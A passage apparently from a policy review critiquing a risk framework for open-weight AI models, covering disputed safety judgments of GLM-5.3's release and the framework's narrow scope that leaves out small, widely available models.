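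Z.ai's part in the framework makes the framework's treatment of GLM-5.3 awkward. Tse and colleagues present the model's release as an example of good practice, with the weights published only after safety evaluations were complete, but Fasano and colleagues judged that the model lacked meaningful safeguards. Both groups have commercial interests in the matter, which is a good reason for someone independent to assign the zones.

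The framework's scope is a larger limitation. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier, and recommends simplified testing and self-governance for models well below it. This saves small developers a lot of work, but it excludes a laptop model that could hold ten thousand scam conversations at once. Even a developer who applied the framework's test for added risk to such a model would probably find very little added risk, because similar models are already free to download.
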